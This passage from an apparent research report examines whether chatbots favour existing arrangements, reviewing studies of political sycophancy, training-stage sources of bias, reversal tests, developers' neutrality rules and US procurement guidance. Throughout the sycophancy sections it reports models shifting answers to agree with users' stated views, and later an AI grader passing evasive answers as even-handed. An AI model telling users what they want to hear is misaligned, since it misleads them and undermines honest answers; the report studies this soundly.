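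Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that models' usual left lean is partly sycophancy. When they asked models which answer an unnamed asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. They chose it 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one. When asked to describe the unnamed asker, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

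Two of their other results make this less convincing. The models placed the unnamed asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. And saying that the question came from "a retiree filling in a survey I got in the mail" moved their answers right only about a fifteenth as far as the conservative Republican did on the same questions. If the models had been leaning left to please a researcher, the retiree should have moved them further. The left lean therefore seems to be a real default, though a single sentence can reverse it.

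The direction of the imbalance isn't consistent across studies either. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave eight models short biographies of users and scored their answers on a five-point scale. Compared with answers to users described as ideologically neutral, answers to liberals shifted by 0.63 points on average and answers to conservatives by 0.41. Six of the eight models shifted more for liberals. The two studies used different models, questions and baselines, so the safest conclusion is that models shift towards both liberal and conservative users.

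### Labels, opinions and arguments

A user's party label and their opinion about the system are separate signals, and models can respond to them differently. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested political identity and stated opinion separately on 13 models, scoring answers from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Changing the user's stated opinion from left to right moved Llama 3.3's answers by 10.3 points, while changing the user's described political group moved them by only 4.6. Kimi K2.5's answers moved 15.8 points toward the group's position and 5.2 points away from the stated opinion. Across the 13 models, those more sensitive to one signal tended to be less sensitive to the other (a rank correlation of −0.76).

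Stated opinions also made answers less balanced. The share that treated only one position as defensible rose from 18% to 38%. A model that otherwise avoids taking sides may take one once somebody expresses a view.

Users can reveal their views through word choice without stating them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Open-weight models supported opposite sides in 16.9% of pairs, and closed models did so in 4.2%.

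Arguments have a similar effect. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four older models the 62 Political Compass statements, alone and with an argument for or against each. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), Command R averaged −0.38 without an argument, +0.39 with a supporting one and −1.04 with a refuting one. But Llama 3.2 agreed slightly more with the statements when the same prompt included a refuting argument.

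One of the statements on which answers changed most easily was that a civilised society must have people above to obey and people below to command. This statement plainly defends hierarchy, so a model with a firm tendency to justify hierarchy should not have abandoned it so easily. However, changing an answer after reading an argument isn't necessarily sycophancy, because a reasonable person would also do so if the argument were good.

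### What real users see

In all these experiments, the prompt included something about the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), instead tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts. In the last days before the midterms, 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races asked it about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. Each user sent every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers' slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without being told which were personalised.

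Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on that scale. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. These preliminary figures suggest that ordinary users mostly get answers that avoid taking sides but tilt slightly towards their own party.

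This comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is much less sycophantic than the models in the other studies. Many people may have said little about politics in their earlier conversations, and a model has less room to agree with the user when asked where a candidate stands than when asked for its own view. The comparison also measures only the effect of memory, so it would miss any slant that ChatGPT gives everyone.

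### Catalonia as a partial test

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) comes closest to separating sycophancy from defence of the system. It used 7,500 conversations with six assistants, in which a scripted user revealed a view over several messages, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Other users asked the question without revealing a view. All six assistants followed the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but none softened its condemnation of Nazism for a sympathiser, so how far an assistant agrees with the user depends heavily on the topic.

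One topic was whether Catalonia, which is part of Spain, should be independent. On a scale from 0 (firmly for staying) to 10 (firmly for independence), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2.8 when the user was a strong unionist and 7.0 when the user strongly supported independence, so it tended to agree with both sides. When the user gave no view, its first answers averaged 6.1, a slight lean against the status quo.

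Other systems leaned the opposite way when the user gave no view, but they rarely took a position. DeepSeek V4 Flash took one in 37 answers, which averaged 3.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 22, which averaged 4.4. In most of its answers, Claude said that Spain should settle the matter within its constitutional framework, which Timoneda scored as leaning towards union. Claude was at least deferring to an existing procedure. Grok 4.3 gave unionist answers to every kind of user, but a political lean could explain that as easily as a preference for existing borders, since Spanish conservatives also oppose independence.

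### How to separate the two

A full test would also vary the user's view in the fairness test proposed earlier, which swaps the labels "current law" and "proposal". The user would call local funding unfair, call it fair, or give no opinion. The table gives invented fairness ratings from 0 to 10 for four models, first for an existing law and then for a proposal.

| The model's tendency | User calls it unfair | No view given | User calls it fair |
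|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy only | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 8 / 8 |
| System justification only | 7 / 4 | 7 / 4 | 7 / 4 |
| Both | 4 / 1 | 7 / 4 | 10 / 7 |
| Political lean towards local funding | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 |

The change in ratings across a row shows how far the model agrees with users. The difference between the two numbers in the middle column shows how much fairer the model rates a policy because it is already the law. Someone who tested the third model only with critics of local funding would see ratings of 4 and below and might conclude that it doesn't defend the system.

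The user should state an opinion rather than a party, because Fu and colleagues found that models can respond very differently to the two. The question should use the same neutral terms throughout. It should also be about a policy that the model rates near the middle when nobody has given a view, to avoid the ceiling in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit.

Researchers should count refusals separately too, because a model can treat users differently by taking a position with some and not others. On abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or less of its answers to anyone else. An average that scored refusals as neutral would hide this difference.

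A model may guess a user's opinion even when the user gives none. Told that local funding is the law, it may infer that the user, like many of their neighbours, supports it, and then agree with that imagined opinion. Researchers could check by asking the model which answer the user hopes to hear, as Törnberg and Schimmel did, and by describing some users as foreigners with no stake in the schools. If the model's answers differ between law and proposal for locals but not for foreigners, it was probably agreeing with the locals rather than defending their system.

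## Which stage of training produces the tendency?

A tendency in a finished chatbot can come from at least five places: the text the base model learned from, the example answers in instruction tuning, approval-based training, written rules that the developer trains the model on, and the system prompt, meaning the instructions the developer puts before each conversation. The hypothesis attributes the tendency to justify the status quo only to approval-based training.

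Suppose a chatbot tends to call existing arrangements fair, and this tendency has a single source. The table shows when the tendency should appear if researchers test each version of the model without a system prompt.

| Source | Base model | After instruction tuning | After approval-based training | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Train on different text |
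| Instruction examples | No | Yes | Yes | Use different examples |
| Approval | No | No | Yes | Use different raters |
| Written rules | No | If the rules shaped the examples | Yes | Leave out the rule |
| System prompt | No | No | No | Add the prompt |

The effect of written rules is hard to separate from that of the other sources, because a developer can use a rule to write example answers or to choose between two answers. The only way to isolate a rule's effect is to repeat the training without it. System prompts are much easier to rule out, since anyone who runs an open model can leave the prompt empty.

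Timing alone can also mislead, which is why the last column matters. In the earlier example of raters who prefer familiar text, the model began to defend local school funding more often, although no rater preferred answers that defended it. The increase happened during approval-based training, but its direction came from the text.

### Political opinions before and after tuning

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine early models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They measured how closely each model's spread of answers matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, where a score of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares an OpenAI base model with a later tuned one.

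| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model matched all three groups less closely than the base model did, but the drop was smallest for liberals. The match got worse partly because the tuned model often put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it gave an answer approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, and no large group of people agrees that much.

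Santurkar and colleagues found that, across the models, tuning shifted the closest match towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The shift towards liberals counts against the hypothesis, at least for economic inequality. The shift towards educated and wealthy people fits it a little better, because people with more education and income justified the system slightly more in the 42-country study. Approval of Biden, then the sitting president, could reflect either left-wing views or support for whoever is in office.

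Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) later used open questions and many more wordings. In *Only a Little to the Left*, they gave 11 models 89 political statements in 30 versions each, some of which reversed the statement's politics. In all three families of open models they tested, the base models scored close to zero on a left-right scale and the instruction-tuned ones leaned left.

However, a base model can score near zero without being moderate, since any model that agrees with left-wing and right-wing statements equally often scores zero, even one that answers at random. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when prompted with "Please respond". So tuning may have made a left-wing lean more consistent rather than created it.

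Neither study separated instruction tuning from approval-based training. Their results make it likely that tuning as a whole moves models left, but don't show which part is responsible.

### What the training text contributes

The text that models are trained on before any tuning already leans left. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify samples of the data behind three open models. These figures are for Olmo 3, whose developer has released the model's data and intermediate versions.

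| Data | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Instruction examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with the positions the models took, and the correlation was already present in most of the base models. This is evidence that the training text is a source of political lean. Instruction examples and preference data could strengthen that lean, because the ratios between left-leaning and right-leaning documents are larger in the later data. But the effect of preference data depends on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones, which counting documents by political lean doesn't measure. We would also learn more about the hypothesis by counting passages that defend or criticise existing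 arrangements.

The way ChatGPT ranks places may come from the text it was trained on. According to CADE's *Oxford Internet Institute study finds ChatGPT reinforces global inequalities*, researchers analysed more than 20 million queries that compared countries, cities and neighbourhoods on traits such as intelligence, safety and happiness. ChatGPT tended to rank richer places higher. Within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, its rankings closely followed existing social and racial divides.

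This resembles the stereotypes that Jost and Banaji wrote about, because calling people in rich places more intelligent makes their wealth look deserved. The researchers blame uneven data, since there is far more English text about some places than others. That seems a more plausible explanation than approval, because few raters would reward a chatbot for calling the people of a poor country unintelligent. But the study tested only a finished chatbot, so the data explanation remains a guess until someone runs the same comparisons on base models.

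If people's status quo bias enters models through pretraining text, base models should imitate people better than tuned models. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested imitation with transcripts of psychology experiments on 208,021 people. They measured the probability each model gave to what the participants did. Base models beat their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

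So training a model into a chatbot may remove some of the biases it picked up from people. The training could also add biases that people don't have, or exaggerate ones they do, as happened with omission bias in the comparison of Llama versions. Binz and colleagues didn't report status quo bias separately.

Rewording a question gives another clue about where a tendency comes from. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, first directly and then in 30 everyday scenarios. When asked for a random popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B chose the monarch in every direct answer and in 93% of the scenarios. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of the scenarios. They call a bias deep if it persists across the scenarios, as with the monarch, and shallow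 if it mostly disappears, as with 42.

Deep biases affected 9.8% of questions in the base model and 12.6% in the finished model. Shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 25.0% with instruction tuning, and to 38.9% by the end of training. If political answers follow the same pattern, which is far from certain, a preference for existing policies that persists across many wordings probably comes from the pretraining text. A preference that appears only when the question uses the word "repeal" is more likely to come from later training.

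### Instruction examples can be enough

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) showed in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that training on a small set of example answers can change a model's politics without human feedback. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers that were dry, factually defensible and either right-leaning or left-leaning. The model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, then shifted in the same direction. The average shift was 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on just 50 examples of workplace advice, which tended to attribute individual complaints to systemic problems, moved the model 0.15 to the left.

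Even training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it started. Graham and colleagues conclude that the balanced data had right-wing implications relative to the original model, but GPT-4.1 may have begun on the left and been pulled towards the middle. Either way, a developer who writes even-handed examples on one subject can change a model's answers on others.

This shows that instruction examples can produce a broad tendency, but not that they usually do. GPT-4.1 was already a finished chatbot, and the extra examples were all about one subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift, and the right-trained model remained significantly shifted in only 2 of 10 categories. Ordinary instruction tuning dilutes any one subject much more than this mixture did. The effect was also smaller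 in Gemma 3, an open model.

Instruction examples can also pass on the effects of human approval indirectly. Graham and colleagues generated their answers with Claude Opus 4, a tuned chatbot, and developers often build training sets the same way. If a tendency first appears with instruction tuning, raters may still have caused it by shaping the chatbot that wrote the examples.

### Can approval create a bias on its own?

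*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that training on human approval can produce the tendency. It measured a bias towards harmless options at each stage of training. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias stayed flat from the base model through instruction tuning, then jumped with direct preference optimisation. In Olmo 3 32B Think, a related model that went through the same stages, the bias stayed close to its base level throughout.

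The Instruct model's preference data compared chat answers, while the Think model's compared the outputs of a strong and a weak reasoner on reasoning tasks. So the bias probably came from what the preferences rewarded, not from the optimisation method. This is what we would expect if the hypothesis were true, and a preference for harmless options is close to the preference for inoffensive answers that the hypothesis assumes. But a model that prefers harmless options won't always defend the status quo, because it could consider an existing policy harmful and recommend ending it.

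Other biases barely change at this stage. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured stereotypes in a much smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, using a test in which a score of 50% means no preference for stereotyped sentences. On stereotypes about rich and poor people, the model scored 71.1% after instruction tuning, 71.6% after direct preference optimisation and 71.1% at the end of training. The half-point change is equivalent to one sentence pair out of 190. The model therefore had these stereotypes before approval-based training and kept them afterwards.

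### What the word-overuse study isolates

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigates why chatbots overuse words like "delve". Juzek and Ward had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts, then listed the words that the tuned version used more. "Nuanced", for example, appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the tuned version's.

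This comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the tuned version had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training. So the researchers added an experiment that imitated the rating process. They made pairs of abstracts with similar length and content, one with many of the listed words and one with few. They recruited 400 people to choose between them, mostly in Africa because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, of which 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the listed words.

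Even a preference this slight could matter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096, and training with a beta of 0.1 would multiply the ratio of the preferred version to the other by about 2.6.

The evidence for the preference is weaker than the main significance test suggests, though, because that test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20. The analysis that allows for differences between people and between abstracts implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. When the abstract with more of the listed words contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. They may have learned to associate "nuanced" with AI, or something other than approval may have made the word common.

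This design would also work well for studying justification of the status quo. Researchers could have two versions of a model continue neutral passages about schools, courts or taxes, and list the claims that the later version makes more often, such as "the system has flaws but works for most people". Using Olmo 3 immediately before and after direct preference optimisation would mostly rule out instruction tuning as the cause of any difference. Researchers could then ask raters to choose between otherwise similar passages with and without the claims on that list. If raters preferred the passages with the claims, approval would be a likely cause of the increase, but this would not be proof, because no model would have been trained on those raters' choices.

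### Has anyone removed the bias?

Another approach is to find a bias inside a finished model and remove it. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups status quo and omission bias under "judgment" biases, alongside biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. It doesn't report separate results for status quo or omission bias, so it doesn't show a reduction in either one.

For the whole family, telling models to consider only the objective facts lowered accuracy by 4.4%. The researchers then tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They found a direction in that activity associated with biased reasoning and subtracted it, which reduced the judgment bias score by 27.9% on average across two models.

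Two further results make this less impressive. Subtracting a random direction worked about as well, so steering may simply have disrupted the models. In Llama, for example, the bias score fell by 0.121 with the learned direction and by 0.111 with random ones, a difference that was not significant. Steering also lowered Qwen's scores on 25 tests of general ability by an average of 19 percentage points. Llama's scores barely fell, but those tests used a steering strength of 0.1, while its best bias reduction needed 2.6.

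Huang and colleagues suggest that judgment biases come from human text, while biases such as picking the first option come from tuning. That may be right, but they tested only tuned models, so their experiments can't distinguish the two sources.

### The decisive experiment

To find out whether approval is the cause, researchers need to change who approves and keep everything else the same. They could start from the base version of Olmo 3 7B and its instruction-tuned version, then collect choices between the same pairs of answers from three groups:

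- people who score high on the General System Justification Scale
- people who score low on it
- a politically mixed group like the one a developer might recruit.

The high and low scorers should have the same mix of political views, ages and education. Otherwise the high scorers would include more conservatives, and the experiment would mostly measure political lean. A fourth set of choices should come from coin flips, to show what the training does when the choices contain no information.

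The researchers would fit one reward model to each set, with the same architecture and number of comparisons, and use each to train a copy of the instruction-tuned model. Using the same beta isn't enough to make the training identical. The trained model depends on reward divided by beta, so doubling the spread of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving beta. The researchers should rescale the rewards to the same spread and compare models that have moved equally far from the instruction-tuned model. They should also use several levels of pressure, since a trait can become more common at one level and less common at another.

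Most of the pairs should be ordinary requests, as in real training. A second run could leave out every political pair. If the model still tended to defend existing arrangements, the tendency would have come from general preferences about things like tone.

The researchers should publish their measures before training anything:

- For avoiding sides, the share of answers that are balanced or decline to answer.
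- For status quo bias, how much more often the model recommends a policy described as current law than the same policy described as a proposal, with "yes" meaning change in half of the questions.
- For system justification, how much fairer the model rates a policy when it is current law, and how often readers who don't know which model wrote an answer say that it defends the system.

Suppose that calling a policy current law raises a model's support for it by 10 percentage points before the approval stage and 15 points after. Detecting that 5-point change reliably would take roughly 3,100 independent answers under each label from each model. Generating that many answers is cheap, but repeated answers about one policy aren't independent, so researchers would need many policies. They should also repeat each training run several times, because two runs on the same data can give different models.

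| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The mixed group's model favours current law more than the starting model and the coin-flip model do | Ordinary approval produces status quo bias |
| The mixed group's model only gives more balanced answers | Approval makes models avoid taking sides, and no more |
| Only the high scorers' model calls current law fairer | Approval passes on raters' attitudes, but a typical group wouldn't produce the tendency |
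| All four models change by the same amount | The training procedure is responsible, not the raters |
| None differs from the starting model | Approval is not the source, at least at this scale |

Researchers have already done several parts of this separately.

| Part | Done so far? |
|---|---|
| An open model with every training stage released | Yes, Olmo 3 |
| Tests of each stage | Yes, for authoritarianism, harmlessness and arbitrary choices, but apparently not for status quo bias |
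| Different preferences at the same stage | Partly. The two Olmo models learned from different kinds of comparison, not from different groups of raters |
| Ratings from people with known politics | Yes, from Stray and colleagues |
| The same policy as current and as new | Yes, in the Waterloo study, but only with finished chatbots |
| Matched reward models from different raters, with identical optimisation and these measures | Apparently not |

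A cheaper first version could use the almost 30,000 approval ratings that Stray and colleagues released, which come from people whose political positions are known. Researchers could fit one reward model to the conservatives' ratings, one to the liberals' and one to a balanced mix, then use each to train a separate copy of the same language model. The data covers only 20 issues and includes no system justification scores, so this couldn't replace the full experiment, but it could show whether changing the raters changes how a model treats existing law.

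## Is a balanced answer already a defence of the status quo?

This report has so far treated avoiding sides and defending the system as different tendencies. One could argue that they are the same, because a user who gets no verdict may do nothing, which leaves the law in place. Critics of local school funding have to persuade people to change it, while its supporters only need people to do nothing, so a chatbot that gives no verdict withholds help that mainly the critics need.

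The argument also concerns which views a balanced answer includes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The current school admissions system has both because people live under it and researchers can study it, while a proposal to assign pupils to schools by national lottery has little of either, partly because few places have tried it.

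OpenAI accepts part of this argument, warning in the same document that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its remedy is a balanced answer, but if a refusal helps the status quo by leaving users' views unchanged, then so does any balanced answer that has the same effect.

OpenAI also makes exceptions to balance, but only for injustices that most people already recognise. For example, a model asked whether slavery should be legal should say clearly that slavery is wrong. In 1800, slavery had many respectable defenders, and a chatbot that covered views according to how widely they were accepted would have spent a good part of its answer on theirs.

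### Zajko's account

*Autocompleting inequality* (Zajko, 2025) makes a more developed version of this argument, describing fine-tuning as "social ordering". The training text contains many social hierarchies. Raters, following their instructions, then flatten some of these and leave others alone, depending largely on which ones could embarrass the company. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce racist and sexist messages, so developers have a commercial reason to suppress such messages.

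According to Zajko, the result is a "liberal" equality that treats everyone alike and insults no group, but doesn't actively oppose systems of domination. Economic class gets little attention because discrimination by class is more socially acceptable.

OpenAI's documentation for its image generator DALL-E 3 showed veterinarians of varied race and age after tuning, but when Zajko requested the same picture 40 times in August 2024, every veterinarian was white. Earlier that year, Google had withdrawn a similar tool after it drew multiracial Nazis. OpenAI may have dropped its diversity tuning to avoid a similar scandal, though Zajko can't confirm this. If so, trying not to offend people left an old stereotype in place.

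Zajko relies mostly on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which are better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what their models learned. Other evidence on class is mixed. Preference training barely changed one small model's stereotypes about rich and poor people, as Zajko would expect, but GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy. Zajko also acknowledges that ChatGPT can argue for either capitalism or socialism.

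### Three replies

The first reply is that balanced answers spread criticism. A parent in a rich district who asks a chatbot about local school funding, instead of asking the neighbours, may read a decent case against it for the first time. People also approve of balanced answers much more than of answers that argue against their view, so they may be more willing to read criticism in a balanced answer. Critics of local funding will read the case for it too, but if most people accept an arrangement, more people will find the criticism new than the defence. Whether balance helps the status quo therefore depends on who asks and what they would have read otherwise.

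The second reply is that if one model gives millions of people its verdict on school funding, its developer gains a great deal of influence over school funding. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for having models follow instructions. If they followed the company's own view of what is good for society instead, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Zajko wants developers to adopt positive values such as justice or substantive equality, but doubts how much we can expect from companies that mainly want to sell products. That doubt seems like a good reason not to have them choose the values. However, developers who choose balance still decide which views count as reasonable, so balance reduces their influence without removing it.

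The third reply is that people who reject both of the usual sides may not agree on anything else. Someone who dislikes both local and equal school funding might want vouchers, a lottery or no private schools. A model that opposed the status quo would still have to choose among these.

These replies are good reasons for a chatbot not to campaign, but they don't solve the problem of inertia. A model could partly address it without giving a verdict. It could state what will happen if nobody acts, for example "Without a new law, poor districts will keep getting $3,000 less per pupil", and it could mention a serious proposal from outside the main debate.

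### When is it reasonable to prefer what exists?

Bostrom and Ord count a preference for the status quo as bias only when it is *inappropriate*, so some such preferences can be reasonable. The most obvious reason to keep the status quo is the cost of switching. In their example, the United States might be right to keep its measurement units even though the metric system is better. But switching costs are usually paid once, while the benefits continue. If a new school funding formula costs $200 per pupil to introduce and brings benefits worth $50 per pupil each year, it pays for itself in four years.

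Another reason is that nobody knows exactly what a reform will do. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Suppose a reform has a 70% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 30% chance of a loss worth 20. Its expected value is 7 − 6 = 1, so it is slightly better than doing nothing.

It also matters whether the legislature can undo a mistake. If it can repeal a failed reform quickly and limit the loss to 2, the expected value rises to 6.4. If the reform involves selling school buildings, and failure would lose 30, the expected value is −2 and the legislature should keep the current policy.

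A reasonable preference for current law should therefore weaken when switching would involve little expense or disruption, the reform is reversible or the benefits are large. If a chatbot cites expense and disruption but recommends current law just as often when the prompt says there would be none, they probably aren't the real reason for its recommendation.

Bostrom and Ord cite a study of Californian electricity customers who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% preferred to keep what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's service. In the second, the figures were 58.3% and 5.8%. Some households may have adapted to their service, but it is hard to believe that so many already had the best combination.

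### The reversal test on a school funding rule

Suppose a rich district spends $15,000 per pupil and a poor one $12,000. If a chatbot advises against both narrowing the $3,000 gap to $2,000 and widening it to $4,000, it fails the reversal test. Only a few of the many possible gaps can be better than both a slightly smaller and a slightly larger one, so it would be a coincidence if the current gap were among them.

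The chatbot could answer that any change is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord's *double* reversal test deals with this reply. Suppose house prices fall in the poor district, reducing its tax revenue, and the state can offer a grant to make up the difference. Years later, prices recover.

| Situation | Local money | State grant | Poor district's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $3,000 |
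| Prices fall, no grant | $11,000 | $0 | $11,000 | $4,000 |
| Prices fall, grant | $11,000 | $1,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Prices recover, grant kept | $12,000 | $1,000 | $13,000 | $2,000 |
| Prices recover, grant withdrawn | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $3,000 |

Suppose the chatbot recommends the grant when prices fall, and recommends keeping it when they recover. It has then endorsed a $2,000 gap at a cost to the state of $1,000 per pupil, the same result as narrowing the gap today. The disruption is also about the same, since the poor district's budget rises from $12,000 to $13,000 either way. If the chatbot still opposes narrowing the gap today, status quo bias is a likely explanation. If it would withdraw the grant once prices recover, perhaps because the state can't afford it permanently, its opposition to narrowing the gap today is consistent.

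The test has several limits:

- It needs something that can go up or down by degrees. A funding gap qualifies, but a choice between local control and a national lottery doesn't.
- It is less informative about large changes. The best gap is more likely to lie somewhere between $0 and $6,000 than between $2,000 and $4,000, so rejecting both extremes is unsurprising.
- It considers only consequences. Someone who thinks that towns have a right to spend their own taxes may oppose narrowing the gap even if the results would be better.
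- Equality can be a special case. If two districts already get equal funding, giving more to either one makes them unequal, so an egalitarian has a good reason to reject both changes.

Because of the last limit, a model with egalitarian values could fail the reversal test in a country with equal funding and pass it in a country with unequal funding, even if it had no preference for existing laws. Bostrom and Ord also observe that their tests may change fewer minds about economic policy than about altering human nature. They suggest people may have less status quo bias about economic policy because they have more experience of changing it.

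A chatbot that never gives a verdict can't fail either test. Researchers would have to look at its reasons instead, for example by checking whether it raises more objections both to narrowing the gap and to widening it than to leaving it alone.

### Where balance misleads

Whether unequal school funding is fair depends on how large the gap is, whether extra money improves pupils' results, and how heavily a town's freedom to spend its own taxes should weigh against a child's opportunities. Public accounts show the size of the gap, and researchers can study the effect of extra money. Only the third question is mainly about values. A chatbot makes a factual error if it replies that "some people say there is a gap, others disagree".

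Under OpenAI's rules, models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions and generally take no stance on moral ones. They should also avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. However, the rules' example of a good answer about taxing the wealthy mixes facts and values. The answer includes the claim that higher taxes could discourage investment and lead rich people to move their wealth abroad, but not researchers' estimates of how large those effects are. A reader can't tell whether capital flight would cost 1% of the new revenue or most of it.

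OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance could help with a question like ours, which assumes that rich districts get more money.

False balance on facts doesn't always favour the status quo. It protects an existing arrangement if it casts doubt on a harm the arrangement causes. But if a country has a successful vaccination programme, treating the vaccine's safety as an open question helps people who want to end the programme.

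### The developers' rules and tests

OpenAI treats objectivity as a default. Users and outside developers who want a one-sided answer have to ask for it explicitly. OpenAI has promised never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written with varying political slants, to measure five kinds of bias.

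Anthropic has similar rules. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would support. The company puts these rules in Claude's system prompt. It has also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit certain character traits. One trait is to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Another is not to push people to challenge their perspectives. Both traits could make Claude less critical of existing arrangements, and neither comes from raters. But the first also protects progressive views, and Anthropic calls this training process experimental.

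To test even-handedness, Anthropic sent six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens health care and then that the law weakens it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers, including its own, were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

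A model grading itself is a concern, but GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's verdict on 92% of the pairs in a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. A more relevant problem here is that an AI grader can mistake an evasive answer for an even-handed one. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

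### The US government's rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It covers language models that the federal government buys and sets out two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The White House budget office followed with guidance in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) describes the aim as reliable outputs free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

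The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) says agencies must include both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* says the guidance took effect in March 2026 and will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Companies have to measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets the companies evaluate themselves.

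The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has also proposed a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that AI systems may not be programmed to favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency revised the draft substantially in June after companies objected. The revision kept the unbiased AI principles, and EPIC, an American privacy group, complains that it doesn't explain how developers should implement or measure "objectivity". The clause was still a proposal in August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement sent the agency its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

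The March draft was less symmetrical than the developers' tests because it singled out a cause that one party mostly supports. The wording of the guidance may also slightly favour the status quo, because a call to change a law sounds more like a "social agenda" than a call to keep it. But a vendor could reasonably apply the phrase to both.

### Could a model pass and still favour what exists?

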